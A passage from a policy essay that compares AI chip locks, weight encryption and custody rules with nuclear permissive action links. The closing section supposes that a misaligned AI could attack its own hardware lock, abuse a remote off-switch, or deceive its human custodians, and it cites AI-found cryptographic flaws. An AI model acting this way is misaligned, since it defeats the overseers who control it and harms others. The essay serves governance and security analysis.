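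Ansari rates software location checks as achievable in the near term and cites one estimate that setting them up and running them would cost under $1 million over several years. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not put this in writing and did not respond when reporters asked about his account.

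A location check works like the sensors that reportedly alerted Soviet commanders when someone moved a tactical warhead. Unlike a lock, it does not stop the chip from working. Chip controls are now weakest at detecting losses quickly. A location check would help with that, but the government would still need a way to respond. Unannounced inspections can also reveal a loss sooner. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections would give owners time to hide evidence.

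### Suspicion of American chips

A government that buys locked chips has to trust whoever holds the keys. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Pakistani officers similarly feared that American lock parts in their warheads would secretly let the United States disable the weapons. A chip license that expires would openly give its issuer that kind of power.

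Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is that whoever could switch off another country's chips would gain leverage that many governments would find unacceptable. Requiring several countries to agree before disabling a chip would reduce that leverage, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

Publishing the design would only partly help. Aarne and Petrie favor designs that anyone can examine, but they warn that experts can miss a subtle weakness, particularly in the physical enclosure. They mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A buyer would also need to know that the chip it received matched the published design.

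RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the history of PALs to advise on this relationship. It argues that the United States may again benefit from making a competitor safer, but that technical cooperation could also improve China's AI capabilities. It therefore considers talks on risk management and incident reporting safer. Ding's study of lock sharing supports this conclusion, since a flexHEG is complex and the two countries' specialists have little trusted contact.

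### How well weights fit the two models

Weights are harder to protect than chips because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The owner may never notice, and cannot recover a copy the way troops might recover a bomb. A lock on the original does not stop someone who has an unencrypted copy from using it.

A lock on weights therefore has to prevent the theft of a usable copy. Encryption can protect well against a thief who tries to guess the key. A 256-bit key, a common length in cryptography, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far more than even a twelve-digit PAL code has. A thief would do better to look for the key or copy the weights while they are unencrypted.

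Chips need the decrypted weights whenever a developer trains, tests or alters the model or serves it to customers, so decryption is frequent in ordinary use. The protection flexHEGs would offer depends on keeping all this work inside approved devices. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues noted that the encrypted computing features of existing AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, although leading models need many chips.

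Encrypted weights also resemble the early atomic bombs with removable capsules. A developer or data center could have the encrypted file while a separate agency held the key. If the agency refused to release the key, the file would be as useless as a bomb without plutonium. This is the best argument for treating encryption as a form of separate custody.

But a key is only information, so it can be copied. The Atomic Energy Commission could count its capsules and take one back after an exercise. An agency that has released a key cannot be sure nobody kept a copy, unless the key stays inside hardware that never reveals it. An agency that took custody of the weights would likewise need proof that the developer had not kept an unencrypted copy. Separate custody of weights therefore depends on a reliable lock, whereas the United States kept bombs in separate custody long before it had reliable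 locks.

AI companies mainly rely on rules about people. When the AI developer Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights would require authorization from two people. This two-person rule within a single company should hinder a disloyal employee or an outsider who has stolen one employee's password, but it offers little protection against the company's leaders, who can change it. The organizers of the August 1991 coup were in a similar position, since they already controlled the institutions that held the Soviet codes.

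Anthropic also limited how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This measure relies on the file being large. For example, if a model's weights took up a terabyte and a thief could remove only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft would take 100 days. The delay is useful only until the thief has the whole file.

None of these controls apply to weights that a developer has published. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting the distribution of models is counterproductive and that governments should build controls into hardware, as one of several layers of protection. A chip lock could still limit who has the computing power to run or retrain a large published model, but it would do little to restrict small models, which can run on ordinary computers.

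### A model that can attack its own lock

Unlike a bomb with a PAL, a capable AI model might look for a way around its safeguards, and it could be running on the chips that the lock is supposed to control. Sastry and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also abuse a remote off-switch to disable other people's computers. Petrie and colleagues would reduce a related danger by keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

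AI models already have some of the skills needed to attack a lock. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software the researchers gave it, including major cryptographic libraries. With the model's help, the researchers also significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. People directed this work, and neither result affected systems in use. But a lock meant to restrain future models has to withstand attackers with these abilities or better ones.

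Human custodians may be useful because they do not depend on a particular piece of mathematics. A person who controls the power supply can still shut down a data center after a model has forged a license. The model might deceive that person, though, or do its damage before anyone notices. This is an argument for using both human custodians and cryptographic controls.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes new ways to attack lattice systems with a quantum computer, while the other three support the security of these systems. The methods pose no immediate threat, but they are relevant to Petrie's advice that some of the locks on each chip should use quantum-resistant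 algorithms, since lattice systems are among the main candidates.

A more serious result followed on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI, another leading developer, announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the New York Times then reported that AI models had found a major vulnerability in elliptic curve cryptography.

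Neither company has linked this discovery to chip locks, but Petrie's main design checks its licenses with elliptic curve signatures. He had warned that a flaw in the signature algorithm could let an attacker produce valid licenses and unlock every chip that relied on the algorithm. The danger depends on whether the new attack can forge signatures and how much computing power it needs.

Petrie's design also builds the public key and the checking circuit permanently into the chip to prevent tampering, so a manufacturer could not replace a broken algorithm on chips it had already sold. His remedy is to give each chip several kinds of lock, including some that use no cryptography and instead compare parts of a long secret stored in both the chip and the regulator's records. Those locks would still work if a mathematical discovery broke the cryptography, but the regulator would have to keep every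 chip's secrets safe for years.
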